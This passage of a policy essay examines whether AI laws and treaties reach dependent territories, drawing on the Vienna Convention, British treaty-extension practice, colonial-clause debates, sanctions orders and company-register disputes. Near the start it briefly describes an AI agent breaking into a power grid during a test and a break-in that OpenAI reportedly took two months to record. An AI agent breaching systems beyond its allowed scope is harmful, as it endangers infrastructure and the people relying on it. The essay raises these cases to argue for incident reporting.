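The United States and China have much less than a supervisory college. In September 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump did not sound eager to share much, saying "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

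The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that by mid-November outside observers were still asking what counts as an incident and who would answer the call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could eventually help evaluators trust each other, although comparing methods falls far short of accepting each other's results.

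The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent afterwards stressed a result on a different subject, an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this understanding.

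A working channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that explanation, because the published accounts of the channel mention no right to see the company's logs, question its staff or visit its data centre. Washington would first need to know about the break-in. OpenAI took almost two months to record the Australian break-in, so the channel would be much more useful if American law required developers to look for such incidents and report them quickly to the federal government.

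## Are dependent territories bound by default when a state makes a law or signs a treaty?

Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is "binding upon each party in respect of its entire territory" unless a "different intention appears from the treaty or is otherwise established". This default would matter if the United States and China turned their talks into a treaty that didn't mention Guam or Hong Kong. Statutes have no common default, because each country's constitution has its own rule. A state's treaty can therefore cover a territory that its AI law does not, or the reverse.

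### How Britain reads Article 29

Article 29 does not mention colonies or dependent territories. *The Application of Treaties to United Kingdom Dependent Territories* (1985), an internal Foreign and Commonwealth Office legal memo, explains that the drafters chose neutral words because some governments thought such terms sounded colonialist. The memo still accepts that "entire territory" includes dependent territories, and that customary law has the same rule. On a plain reading, a British ratification that names no territories covers all of them.

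British officials, by contrast, assume that a treaty with no clause on dependent territories does not cover them by default. Since 1967, Britain has listed the territories it wants such a treaty to cover in its instrument of ratification, the document by which a state formally accepts a treaty. If the document refers only to "the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland", officials treat the territories as left out. When Britain ratified a convention on the financing of aircraft and other mobile equipment, for instance, it named Gibraltar, the Cayman Islands and Guernsey (UK government, 2015).

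The legal argument rests on the words "otherwise established". According to the memo, a different intention can be established by a treaty's wording or subject, or by what a state declares when it negotiates, signs or ratifies. The lawyers thought a consistent practice could also establish one, and that there were at least "respectable grounds" for arguing this. They considered telling all other governments about the practice, as Britain had done for the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man in 1950. They decided against it because a challenge to the announcement would have left Britain worse off than saying nothing.

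The Foreign and Commonwealth Office noted in the same memo that nobody had challenged the practice in 17 years. This is weak evidence that other governments agreed with it, since the claim comes from the government that benefits and others may not have noticed. But Britain has continued the practice for four more decades, and treaty offices process its later additions as routine. The Council of Europe's *Notification of Declaration of Territorial Application* (2025) records one such addition, which extended a prisoner-transfer protocol to cover the British military bases in Cyprus. Argentina has objected to some British extensions, but the British reply reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, shows that the dispute was over who owns the Falkland Islands and nearby territories.

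A case about Macau suggests that a court may be less accommodating. China signed an investment treaty with Laos in 1993, six years before Portugal handed Macau back. Sanum, a Macau company, later brought a claim against Laos under the treaty, and the Chinese and Laotian governments exchanged letters agreeing that the treaty did not cover Macau. In 2016 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that it did. The judges started from the rule in Article 29 and found that nobody had established a different intention before the dispute began, so the letters came too late. China's foreign ministry called the ruling incorrect. A government that wants to leave a territory out is safest saying so in writing when it ratifies.

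### How a British territory joins a treaty

Under current guidance, issued in 2022 by the FCDO (formerly the Foreign Office), officials should consult the overseas territories early and normally give them at least four weeks to reply. A territory that wants to join a treaty sends a table matching its own laws to the treaty's articles, and the British government checks whether the laws are good enough. Britain can encourage a territory to join but "cannot compel" it to ask.

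Britain has good reason to check before extending a treaty to a territory, because it is responsible under international law if the territory breaks the treaty. The territories also differ greatly in what they can manage. Bermuda has about 64,000 people and a parliament dating from 1620, while the Pitcairn Islands have about 50 people and an island council.

Gibraltar or Jersey would therefore need suitable AI laws before it could join an AI treaty. Even a territory that already had them would have to wait. For requests made after Britain has ratified, the guidance allows about four weeks for checking and another four for the paperwork, and the treaty may then impose its own delay.

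### Other countries with territories

Denmark follows the plain reading of Article 29, so its treaties cover Greenland and the Faroe Islands unless it declares otherwise. It often does so to give their governments time to decide whether to join. Denmark excluded Greenland when it ratified the Paris climate agreement in 2016, and Greenland's parliament did not vote to join until 2023.

The Kingdom of the Netherlands accepts treaties separately for its parts. For a convention on preventing terrorism, the Council of Europe (2025) lists November 2010 for the European Netherlands, May 2015 for Aruba, October 2019 for the Caribbean part of the Netherlands and March 2024 for Curaçao. These seem to be the dates when the convention took effect in each place, which would mean it took effect in Curaçao more than 13 years after the European Netherlands.

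When New Zealand ratifies a treaty, it usually writes in an exception for Tokelau, a group of three Pacific atolls. The standard wording excludes Tokelau until New Zealand has consulted it and lodged a further declaration. This has the same practical effect as the British method, but other parties can see the exclusion in the ratification.

Under the Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macau, which serve as their constitutions, China's central government decides whether a treaty applies to each territory after asking for the local government's views. The Sanum case showed that a foreign court might not treat this domestic rule as enough to displace Article 29.

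The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, though it regards much of the convention as binding custom. American treaties normally cover territories such as Guam and Puerto Rico without any extra step, and exceptions are usually written into the text. American tax treaties generally define the United States to exclude its territories.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

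The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Article 32 of the text published by the Council of Europe is a territorial application clause. It allows three things:

- When a state or the EU signs or ratifies, it may specify which territories the convention will apply to.
- It can add other territories later by sending a declaration.
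- It can withdraw a declaration for any territory named in it.

Additions and withdrawals take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If a British declaration adding Gibraltar arrived on 10 March, the convention would apply there from 1 July.

The clause does not cover a party that specifies nothing, so Article 29 of the Vienna Convention would presumably apply. A party that stayed silent might also find it hard to remove a territory later, because Article 32 provides only for withdrawing a declaration and there would be none to withdraw. To remove the territory, the party might have to leave the convention.

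Article 33 also lets federal states limit their obligations to fit the division of power between the central government and "constituent states or other similar territorial entities". The United States could argue that Guam is such an entity. If that were right, the convention would bind the federal government, but on matters that Guam controls, the federal government would only have to encourage Guam to act.

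The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026, and only the EU has ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, to enter into force. Until then, signatories only have to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains.

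Only two signatories have made declarations about territory. Ukraine has excluded the areas under Russian occupation until it regains full control of its border and restores constitutional order there. The EU has declared that the convention will apply wherever its founding treaties do. Britain and the United States signed on the first day and have named no territories, although they can still do so when they ratify. If they ratified without naming any, the United States would normally regard Guam as covered, while Britain would regard Gibraltar as excluded, even though both ratified under the same clause.

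No EU member state has signed the convention in its own name. Greenland, French Polynesia and Curaçao are outside it for now, because the EU's declaration does not cover them and Denmark, France and the Netherlands have not accepted the convention on their behalf. Denmark might be able to join for Greenland alone, as it has joined some fisheries organisations for Greenland and the Faroes.

Joining the convention would change little for frontier developers at first. It requires governments to mandate testing of AI systems before their first use only "where appropriate", so a territory could join without taking on a firm duty to have frontier models tested.

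### Why EU law applies in Réunion but not in Greenland

The EU's founding treaties divide most of its members' distant territories into two groups. Nine are outermost regions: the Azores, Madeira, the Canary Islands, French Guiana, Guadeloupe, Martinique, Mayotte, Réunion and Saint-Martin. EU law applies there automatically, although the EU can adapt it to local conditions. The AI Act therefore applies to a model sold in Réunion as it does to one sold in Paris.

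Another 13 are overseas countries and territories, including Greenland, French Polynesia, Aruba and Curaçao. They have a special association with the EU, mostly for trade and development. In the *Leplat* case (1992), the EU's Court of Justice held that the general rules of the founding treaties do not apply to them unless a provision expressly refers to them. The AI Act contains no such reference. (The Faroe Islands are in neither group, and the founding treaties exclude them separately.)

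Greenland joined the European Communities with Denmark in 1973, voted to leave in 1982 and left in 1985. Most Greenlanders are still EU citizens because they are Danish citizens. Their citizenship does not extend the AI Act to Greenland, because whether the Act applies depends on where people supply and use AI.

A developer that trains a model at the large data centre planned near Kangerlussuaq and sells it in Germany owes the same EU duties as any other foreign provider. If the model and everything made with it stay in Greenland, the Act almost certainly does not apply, though it could if staff used the model from Copenhagen.

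Denmark or Greenland could fill the gap by adopting similar rules, but territories do not always get the current version of a law. Greenland's data protection law is based on a Danish act from 2000, which Denmark extended to the island in 2016. Denmark replaced that act at home in 2018, when the EU's newer data protection rules took effect.

### Three ways to write a British statute

An act of the British Parliament that does not specify where it extends normally covers only the United Kingdom. It also covers the territories if it would make no sense otherwise, which lawyers call extension by necessary implication. The Succession to the Crown Act 2013, which ended the preference for sons over daughters in the line to the throne, has no extent clause. It still extends to the Crown Dependencies and overseas territories, as earlier acts on the accession and on regents did. Otherwise Jersey could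 in theory have ended up with a different monarch from England.

A court would be unlikely to read an AI safety act the same way, because a duty to test models in London still works if Jersey has no such duty. The argument for reading it that way is stronger for a ban on superintelligence, since one project in Gibraltar could defeat the ban's purpose, but judges would probably still expect Parliament to say that it meant to create crimes in another legal system.

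The second form is the permissive extent clause. The Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024, which Parliament repealed the following year, covered the United Kingdom. It also let the King, on ministers' advice, make an Order in Council extending any part of it to the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man, "with or without modifications". An AI law would need that flexibility, for example to replace a reference to the British regulator with a local official. But ministers can use such a clause only for the places it names, and this one did not name Gibraltar or any other overseas territory. The superintelligence bill has no permissive clause.

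The third form is a clause that the government widens as territories agree to be included. In 2025 the government introduced a bill so that Britain could join a UN treaty on marine life in the high seas. It asked the Crown Dependencies whether they wanted the permissive extent clause to include them. The Isle of Man said yes, and the government tabled an amendment to add it. Parallel Parliament's *Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction Bill Debate* records the MP Sarah Champion asking officials to consult the Channel Islands "one last time" before the bill went to the House of Lords. The minister, Seema Malhotra, promised to continue the conversations and said the government would extend provisions to the Isle of Man and the overseas territories only with their agreement.

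The Isle of Man would therefore consent twice, first to being named in the clause and later to any order made under it. That is a sensible courtesy for a law about marine life, but it would be a problem if a developer had already started building in a territory that had declined to be named, because Parliament would have to amend the act before ministers could act.

Parliament can legally legislate for the territories without their consent, although by convention it seeks the Crown Dependencies' agreement on local matters. An AI bill could at least name every territory in its permissive clause and leave the question of consent until ministers wanted to make an order. If a territory refused, the government could best justify overriding it by treating dangerous AI development as a security matter. The FCDO guidance describes Britain as generally responsible for the overseas territories' defence,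 external relations and internal security, while their own governments run much of the rest.

### American territories and other silent statutes

Congress can legislate directly for American territories, which do not count as foreign countries under the presumption against extraterritoriality. Many federal statutes define where they apply. Title VII, the employment discrimination law, defines "State" to include Puerto Rico, Guam, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands. Federal statutes also generally have the same force in Puerto Rico as in the states unless they are "locally inapplicable" or Congress provides otherwise. A federal duty to test frontier models would therefore probably apply in Guam and Puerto Rico, but a definition that listed only the 50 states could leave them out by accident.

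American export rules also count the territories as part of the United States. Sending Nvidia chips from California to Guam is not an export, so the licence rules for foreign data centres do not apply.

Guam is outside California's legal territory, just as Nevada is. But California's AI law, SB 53, could still cover a developer headquartered in San Francisco that trained a model in Guam, because the law applies to whoever does the training. A developer based in Guam with no business in California could raise the same constitutional objections as one in Norway. Guam's legislature can pass its own AI law, as a state's can, but federal law can override it.

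Whether dependent territories are bound by default varies. Suppose that Castor, the fictional developer, has a data centre in one of its home country's dependent territories. The home country then passes a law requiring tests at every large data centre "in the country" and does not mention its territories.

| If the data centre is in | Would the law normally apply there? |
|---|---|
| Gibraltar | No, because a silent British act covers only the United Kingdom |
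| Guam | Probably, although the law's definitions could exclude it |
| Réunion | Yes, because French statutes apply automatically in overseas departments |
| French Polynesia | No, because most French statutes apply there only if they say so |
| Hong Kong | No, because a national law applies there only if Beijing adds it to a list in the Basic Law |

Greenland is harder to classify because Danish statutes usually exclude it and the Faroe Islands expressly, but often allow a royal decree to bring the law into force there with changes, much like a British permissive extent clause. Greenland has also taken over many areas of policy from Denmark, and a Danish decree could be challenged if it covered one of them.

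### What the territories have done themselves

A territory left out of its parent state's AI law can write its own. The Isle of Man has shown the most interest among Britain's territories. In *Isle of Man stakes its claim on AI governance*, Horton (2025) reports that the government planned to open a National Office for AI Development and Regulation by the end of 2025. Its main aims were to keep the island competitive, find business opportunities in regulation and save £50 million over five years by digitising public services. The chief minister, Alfred Cannan, saw an opportunity "if we can figure out where regulation or legislation can give us competitive advantage".

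Cannan also had "no plans" to adopt parts of the EU's AI Act "during this administration", according to Manx News' *Island Won't Adopt EU AI Act*. A national AI strategy might still borrow from it where relevant. The island was due to elect a new parliament in September 2026, so his successors may take a different view.

Two lawyers from the offshore firm Harneys surveyed the British territories in Cayman Finance's *The use and regulation of artificial intelligence offshore* (2026). They knew of no offshore jurisdiction that had regulated AI comprehensively. The Cayman Islands came closest, with an AI task force and a target of mid-2027 for a draft framework. The Cayman government has also drafted a policy on how its civil servants use AI.

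The British Virgin Islands have no AI law, so companies there follow general rules on contracts, negligence, data protection and finance. Anguilla has no AI framework either. It earned $39 million in 2024, nearly a quarter of its revenue, from selling internet addresses that end in ".ai". In July 2025, Bermuda's financial regulator published a discussion paper on AI in banks and insurers.

Most of this work concerns banks, insurers and government offices using AI that others built, which makes sense for islands that depend largely on financial services. But a rule on how an insurer uses a chatbot would not require the owner of a large data centre to report a training run or test a model for dangerous capabilities.

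The gap could matter soonest in Gibraltar, where a 250-megawatt data centre is planned. Gibraltar left the EU with Britain, so the AI Act does not apply there, and it does not appear to have its own frontier AI law. According to the FCDO guidance, Gibraltar bases its legislation on Britain's and needs to see British drafts early. It might well copy a British frontier AI law without an order from London, but Britain currently has none.

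## Does automatic cover work better than opt-in for dependent territories?

Gibraltar can copy British laws at its own pace, and Britain can wait for Gibraltar to ask before extending a treaty to it. Around 1950, governments at the United Nations argued over whether this opt-in approach was good enough or whether treaties should bind colonies automatically. Later treaties handled this in different ways, and Britain's record under them shows roughly how long a territory can stay outside a rule when someone has to opt it in.

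### The fight over colonial clauses

A colonial clause was a treaty article on whether the treaty applied to a party's colonies. *Colonial Clauses and Federal Clauses in United Nations Multilateral Instruments* (Liang, 1951) describes three forms. The first excluded colonies until the colonial power added them, the second included them unless the colonial power excluded them, and the third always included them. Delegates who attacked "the colonial clause" usually meant one of the first two forms, which gave the colonial power a choice.

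The General Assembly was inconsistent about such clauses. In 1947 it removed them from three older conventions on trafficking in women and obscene publications. A year later, a Soviet attempt to change the clause in a new protocol on narcotic drugs failed by 25 votes to 17. A 1949 trafficking convention then covered colonies automatically. In October 1950 an Assembly committee had to decide the same question for a planned covenant on human rights.

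Britain's delegate, Lord Macdonald, wanted an opt-in clause. According to the minutes of the UN General Assembly's *Third Committee 294th Meeting* (1950), he explained that Britain normally consulted local governments before taking on obligations for them. Automatic cover would take that choice away, so he thought it illogical to demand both self-government for the colonies and treaties that bound them automatically. He also warned that ratification would be delayed, because without the clause Britain would have to consult every colony first.

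India's delegate, Lakshmi Menon, replied that the clause would let the colonial powers impose their will. She added that the covenant was needed most in the colonies, where abuses were most frequent. The United Nations' legal memo *Draft Convention Relating to the Status of Refugees* (1951) summarises the other speeches. Syria's delegate worried that the territories' rulers would refuse to apply the covenant, not that the territories would refuse it. Yugoslavia's delegate pointed out that a treaty granting people rights imposes nothing on them. Pakistan's delegate asked why, if the colonial powers did not claim to represent the colonies, nobody had proposed inviting the colonies to send their own representatives.

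Belgium hoped to choose when to apply the covenant in the Congo. René Cassin of France, who had helped write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, saw no difficulty with the basic rights in the first draft. But he expected later treaties on subjects like family law, which France might carry out within months at home but only after many years overseas. If such treaties had to apply everywhere at once, he feared governments would agree only to rules their least developed territories could meet. Lebanon's delegate would accept a colonial clause in a treaty on road transport but not in one on human rights.

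Lord Macdonald's argument was a good one for colonies with a strong elected government. In many others, a governor appointed by London still had the last word, so consulting the colony could largely mean consulting London's own official.

The UN General Assembly sided with India. In Resolution 422 (V) of 4 December 1950, printed in its *Resolutions adopted on reports of the Third Committee*, it asked for an article applying the covenant equally to the colonial power and "to all the territories" that power governed.

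That article never reached the final text. By 1966 the covenant had become two, and dozens of former colonies had joined the UN. Several of their delegates disliked the automatic article because it seemed to accept that colonies would continue to exist. According to the UN General Assembly's *Third Committee, 1411th Meeting* (1966), the committee deleted it from the covenant on economic and social rights by 92 votes, including Britain's, to none, with 10 abstentions. The UN's chief lawyer had just advised that a treaty with no such article would, in principle, bind all of a party's territories anyway. France's delegate warned that deletion would have a very different effect from the one most delegates wanted.

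The French warning turned out to be fair. Within about a year, Britain had begun naming the territories it wanted a treaty to cover when the treaty itself didn't specify them. The UK Parliament's *British Virgin Islands*, a list of treaty actions for that territory, shows that Britain extended both covenants to the islands on 20 May 1976, the day it ratified them. The islands were covered, as India had wanted, but Britain had still chosen which territories to include.

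### Four treaties, three defaults

| Treaty | Is a territory bound by default? | What must the state do? |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficking convention (1949) | Yes. The word "State" includes all of a party's territories | Nothing |
| European Convention on Human Rights (1950), Article 56 | No | Send a declaration naming the territory, whenever it likes |
| Slavery convention (1956) | Yes, unless law or practice requires the territory's consent | Try to get consent within 12 months of signing, then report the result |
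| Narcotics convention (1961) | Yes, with a similar exception | Try to get consent "within the shortest time possible" |

Article 56 (originally Article 63) was controversial too. Léopold Senghor, then a member of the French parliament and later the first president of Senegal, argued against it in the Council of Europe's assembly. The assembly voted to delete it, but the member governments kept it.

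The middle form worked quickly for Britain. Britain ratified the slavery convention in April 1957 and extended it to the British Virgin Islands a little over four months later. With the narcotics convention, the wait was just under five months. Britain never joined the 1949 trafficking convention, so that convention's automatic clause has never covered any British territory. The clause was probably not the only reason Britain stayed out, since it also objected to the convention's requirements on prostitution.

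Opt-in under the European Convention on Human Rights was quick at first. Britain extended the convention to the British Virgin Islands in October 1953, seven weeks after the convention took effect. But Britain did not extend the first protocol, which protects property, education and free elections, to the islands until February 1988, more than 35 years after ratifying it.

Gaps like that can suit the home government. In 2001 the British foreign secretary had officials in South Georgia, a British territory in the South Atlantic, refuse a fishing licence to a company called Quark. Quark complained to the European Court of Human Rights under the first protocol. The court rejected the complaint in 2006 because Britain had never extended the protocol to South Georgia. It held that the protocol did not apply even though the decision came from London. Under an opt-in AI law, ministers could similarly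 avoid safety obligations by having a government project train its model in a territory they had left out.

### How long did the territories wait?

Two newer treaties allow a fuller comparison, one of which is the UN convention against corruption. The UK Government's *United Nations Convention against corruption* (2006) gives the date Britain ratified it. In a review, UNODC, the UN office on drugs and crime, mentions that Britain first extended the convention to the British Virgin Islands, and congratulates Britain on adding Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. United Nations notices (2018, 2020, 2023) cover Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and Gibraltar.

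The other is a convention under which tax authorities help each other, for example by exchanging information about taxpayers. Its dates come from the UK Government's *United Kingdom Treaty Action Bulletin for October 2013* (2013) and *Bulletin November 2013* (2013).

| Treaty and British ratification | Territory | Extended | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption convention, 9 February 2006 | British Virgin Islands | 12 October 2006 | 8 months |
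| | Jersey, Guernsey, Isle of Man | 9 November 2009 | 3 years 9 months |
| | Bermuda | 4 June 2018 | 12 years 4 months |
| | Cayman Islands | 14 December 2020 | 14 years 10 months |
| | Gibraltar | 20 October 2023 | 17 years 8 months |
| Tax assistance convention, 24 January 2008 | Cayman Islands | 4 October 2013 | 5 years 8 months |
| | Anguilla, British Virgin Islands, Gibraltar, Isle of Man | 13 November 2013 | 5 years 10 months |

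Some territories have waited longer. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Treaty Action Bulletin March 2016* (2016) records that the 1979 convention on discrimination against women reached Anguilla and the Cayman Islands that month, almost 30 years after Britain ratified it. A notice from the United Nations (2015) shows that Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands waited nine and a half years for the UN convention against organised crime, which Britain ratified on the same day as the corruption convention.

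Britain is not unusually slow to extend treaties to its territories. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against corruption*, that convention took effect in the European Netherlands in November 2006, but the entries for Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten were still blank in May 2024. An average of the British waits would leave out similar blanks, since it would count only the territories that joined.

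The figures also exaggerate the gap in some ways. Britain normally checks a territory's laws before extending a treaty to it, so the laws usually come first. Bermuda's Bribery Act took effect nine months before the corruption convention did there, and the Cayman Islands had an anti-corruption law in force almost 11 years before the convention applied to them. The tax figures are counted from Britain's ratification of the original convention, but the territories joined an amended version that Britain did not ratify until June 2011. Measured from then, they waited a little over two years.

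Small administrations are part of the explanation. The 14 overseas territories have about 270,000 people in total, and according to FCDO guidance for officials, they have to consider several treaties every year and cannot deal with everything quickly. Britain also prefers to extend a treaty to several territories at once after ratifying it, so a territory that is ready early may have to wait for the others.

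But capacity can't explain why the British Virgin Islands joined the corruption convention in eight months and the main convention on enforcing arbitration awards 38 years after Britain did. Political pressure seems to matter more. In June 2013 the prime minister, David Cameron, was about to host a G8 summit where he wanted to discuss tax evasion. He got the territories with financial centres to promise to join the tax convention, and five of them were in it within five months. Nobody seems to have pushed as hard on arbitration or women's rights.

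An AI law with opt-in cover could therefore take a few months to reach Gibraltar if the prime minister cared about it, or 17 years if nobody did. A developer choosing where to put a data centre needs the gap in cover to last only as long as its project, perhaps two years to build the site and several months to train a model.

### What happened with weapons and sanctions

Governments can be slow to extend obligations to dependent territories even when security is at stake. Britain ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in May 1996 and passed an act to carry it out. The UK Government's *Chemical Weapons (Overseas Territories) Order 2005* (2005) extended that act to the overseas territories in April 2005, nearly nine years after ratification. Part of the work was adapting the act to individual territories, since the order makes separate changes for Bermuda, for Pitcairn and for two territories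 with no permanent population.

Even before the order, the act's main crimes applied to British nationals and to companies formed in the United Kingdom, wherever they acted. A British chemist who made nerve gas in Anguilla in 1998 would have broken British law, but a foreign chemist working beside him would not have. The act's licensing and inspection rules also did not apply on the island. An AI law could use the same approach to reduce the harm from a delay in extending it to the territories, but this would not cover foreign developers, who are the most likely to treat a British territory as just another offshore location.

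Territorial coverage worked better for nuclear weapons, at least for Britain. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) made Latin America and the Caribbean a zone without nuclear weapons. Under its Additional Protocol I, outside powers that ratify agree to apply the same ban in every territory in the zone for which they are responsible, and they cannot choose which territories to include. Britain ratified the protocol on 11 December 1969, and it covered the British Virgin Islands from the start. The Netherlands followed in 1971, the United States in 1981 and France only in 1992.

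France's 25-year delay is close to what Lord Macdonald predicted in 1950, though consulting the territories did not cause it. Under an automatic clause, a state can't leave a difficult territory for later, so a doubt about one place can keep the whole state out. Under an opt-in clause, the delay falls on the territories instead. For an AI treaty, the better choice depends on which delay is worse, and waiting 25 years for a country with major developers would be far worse than waiting 12 for Bermuda.

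Sanctions are the best working example of extending rules to the territories quickly. Section 63 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers extend British sanctions rules to the overseas territories by Order in Council. The UK Government's *The Chemical Weapons (Sanctions) (Overseas Territories) Order 2020* (2020) extended the rules on people involved with chemical weapons "as amended from time to time", so when ministers change those rules, the change also takes effect in the territories without another order or further consent.

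Better Regulation's *Explanatory Note* (2020), which reproduces the government's account of that order, says the order covers every overseas territory except Bermuda and Gibraltar. The exception lets those two, which have the most developed legal systems of the territories, put sanctions into force through their own laws, while the UK government legislates for the others. This arrangement depends on Bermuda and Gibraltar keeping their laws in line with British sanctions, but both have strong reasons to, since foreign banks would avoid a territory that ignored those sanctions.

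### The dispute over company registers

The same 2018 act also caused a long quarrel. Many criminals and tax evaders hide money in companies whose real owners outsiders cannot identify. Britain has had a public register of the people who control its companies since 2016, and campaigners wanted the same in the overseas territories, where hundreds of thousands of companies are registered. In May 2018 two MPs, Labour's Margaret Hodge and the Conservative Andrew Mitchell, had enough support to defeat the government, so ministers accepted their amendment, which became section 51 of the act.

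The measure caused fury in the territories. The Cayman premier, Alden McLaughlin, compared it to colonial despotism, and hundreds of people marched in the capital of the British Virgin Islands. Territory leaders had not agreed to the measure and had no votes in the Parliament that passed it. They also complained that it left out Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, which compete with the territories for the same business.

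Section 51 required ministers to prepare a draft order by the end of 2020 for any territory without a public register. It set no deadline for making the order or opening the registers. Ministers published the draft on time, and by then all the territories had promised to comply. The draft gave them until the end of 2023.

Then, in November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that opened such registers to everyone, because it intruded too far on owners' privacy. The ruling did not bind the territories, but it gave them a defensible reason to hesitate, and most missed the 2023 date. In November 2024 the larger financial centres agreed with Britain to grant narrower access by June 2025, to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists investigating financial crime. The Cayman Islands did so early in 2025, but the British Virgin Islands missed this date too and postponed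 access until 2026. Gibraltar and Montserrat had already opened their registers to the public. At the end of 2025, more than seven years after the act, no government had made the order.

Parliament had the legal authority and had used it, but ministers did not want a constitutional fight with governments whose main industry was at stake. Registers also needed more cooperation than sanctions do. A sanctions order binds banks and individuals directly, whereas the draft order on registers would have required each territory's government to pass laws and set up and run a new service.

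An AI safety duty would be closer to sanctions in this respect, because it can bind the AI developer directly and require little from the local government. The territories also have no AI industry yet, so they have few AI jobs and little AI tax revenue to defend. That could change quickly. The developer of the data centre planned in Gibraltar has put its cost at £1.8 billion, more than half of Gibraltar's annual economic output. Once a site like that is running, the territory hosting it could resist new duties as hard as the British Virgin Islands resisted the registers. Parliament would find it easier to legislate before such a site opens.

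Britain has sometimes overruled a territory quickly. In 1967 Parliament passed an act against pirate radio, the unlicensed stations that broadcast from ships outside British waters. One of the ships was anchored off the Isle of Man, where people liked the station and the publicity it brought, and the island's parliament refused to pass a matching law. The British government extended the act to the island by Order in Council, and the ban began there on 1 September, about two weeks after it began in Britain. The government could do this because the act already had a permissive extent clause and ministers were willing to use it.

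### Should Britain extend an AI duty without asking?

The main argument for automatic cover is that opt-in leaves gaps. A lenient territory would attract the developer with most to hide, and one such territory might be enough for that developer to escape the rules. Someone who favours opt-in could reply that other laws usually reach a developer in a dependent territory. American export rules still apply to chips after they are sent abroad, the developer's own state may regulate it wherever it trains, and the EU can act if it sells in Europe. This is a fair reply for a company like OpenAI or Google, but it is weaker for a new company whose home state has no AI law and which doesn't plan to sell in Europe. Such a company also has more reason to look for a gap.

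Automatic cover also saves time. The pirate radio case shows that ministers can act in weeks if Parliament has given them the power in advance, but in that case everybody could see the ship. Ministers might not hear about a training run on rented computers until it was over, when it would be too late for a new law to require a test before the run.

Self-government is the most serious objection to automatic cover. Bermudians elect their own parliament and have no MPs at Westminster. India's 1950 argument doesn't fully answer this objection, because a human rights covenant mostly benefits the territory's own people, while much of the benefit of testing a frontier model goes to people elsewhere. The better answer is that a territory's right to run its own affairs doesn't easily extend to an activity that could seriously harm other countries. Other governments would hold Britain responsible if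 a model trained in Gibraltar attacked their hospitals.

That answer justifies only a narrow law covering testing, security and incident reports for the most capable models, and the power to stop a dangerous training run. It doesn't justify London deciding whether Gibraltar should have a data centre, how to tax it, or how local banks use chatbots.

Critics can also say that small governments, such as Pitcairn's, could not enforce the duty because they will not employ model evaluators. But the law can give the job to someone else. Orders extending sanctions, for example, generally let a territory's governor issue licences with the foreign secretary's consent. A British regulator could test a Gibraltar developer's models and charge the developer for the work. The danger is that Parliament extends the duty without giving anyone the money or instructions to enforce it. Foreign governments might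 then believe that someone was checking a site when the law merely listed its territory in a schedule.

Consent raises a different problem, because the government giving it may badly want the investment. If Castor, the fictional developer, offered a territory a project worth half its annual output, its ministers might agree to almost anything, including staying out of an AI law. That is a reason not to let the territory decide alone, but Britain can still ask for its views. The FCDO guidance already sets a reasonable standard for this, under which officials should not rush consultation, treat it as a formality or take silence as agreement, but may set deadlines. A British government could consult every territory while it drafted the bill, as it does with treaties, and then decide.

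### Does Anguilla need an AI law?

Most of the territories have no large data centre and will probably never have one. Training a model with 10^26 operations in about four months would take about 25,000 Nvidia H100s. With their servers and cooling, they would need very roughly 35 megawatts, which is more electricity than the whole of Anguilla uses. Newer chips would need less, but the developer would still have to build a power station, which the Anguillan government would notice. Automatic cover of Anguilla would therefore have almost no effect on training and impose almost no burden.

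Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. A two-terabyte model fits on one or two of Nvidia's current eight-chip servers, which could sit in an ordinary office building. Thieves who copied a model could run it in Anguilla, though only for a few users at a time. A duty to protect or switch off copies of models would be useful even where nobody could train one, and so would making it a crime to knowingly run a stolen copy.

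A law that applied only to sites in a territory would miss companies registered there that arrange training runs elsewhere. The British Virgin Islands have about 30,000 people and several hundred thousand companies, most of which do business somewhere else. Castor could register a subsidiary there to sign the contract for a training run in Norway. If the law also covered companies formed in a territory, Britain could fine the subsidiary or have the local registrar strike it off, even with no AI chips on the islands.

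So a territory without large data centres may need only a small part of the law, covering stolen models and companies registered there. The duties for training sites can go unused until somebody plans to build one.

### Between automatic and opt-in

Parliament could combine the two defaults in several ways. One is automatic cover with a dated opt-out:

> This Act extends on 1 January 2029 to each territory listed in the Schedule, except one whose legislature has resolved before that date to remain outside it.

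Each territory would get a real choice and a deadline, and one that acted slowly would be covered by default, whereas under the corruption convention slow territories were left out. The design treats silence as agreement, against the FCDO's advice, but the territory could vote at any time before a known date, so its silence would mean something different from a failure to answer a letter. The bigger weakness is that the territory most likely to opt out is the one where a developer is waiting to set up. Parliament could reduce this risk by accepting opt-outs only from territories with equivalent duties in their own law, as Bermuda and Gibraltar have for sanctions.

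Another way is to make cover automatic only for very large projects:

> The duties in Part 2 apply in every listed territory to anyone who carries out any part of a training run there, if the whole run uses more than 10^26 operations.

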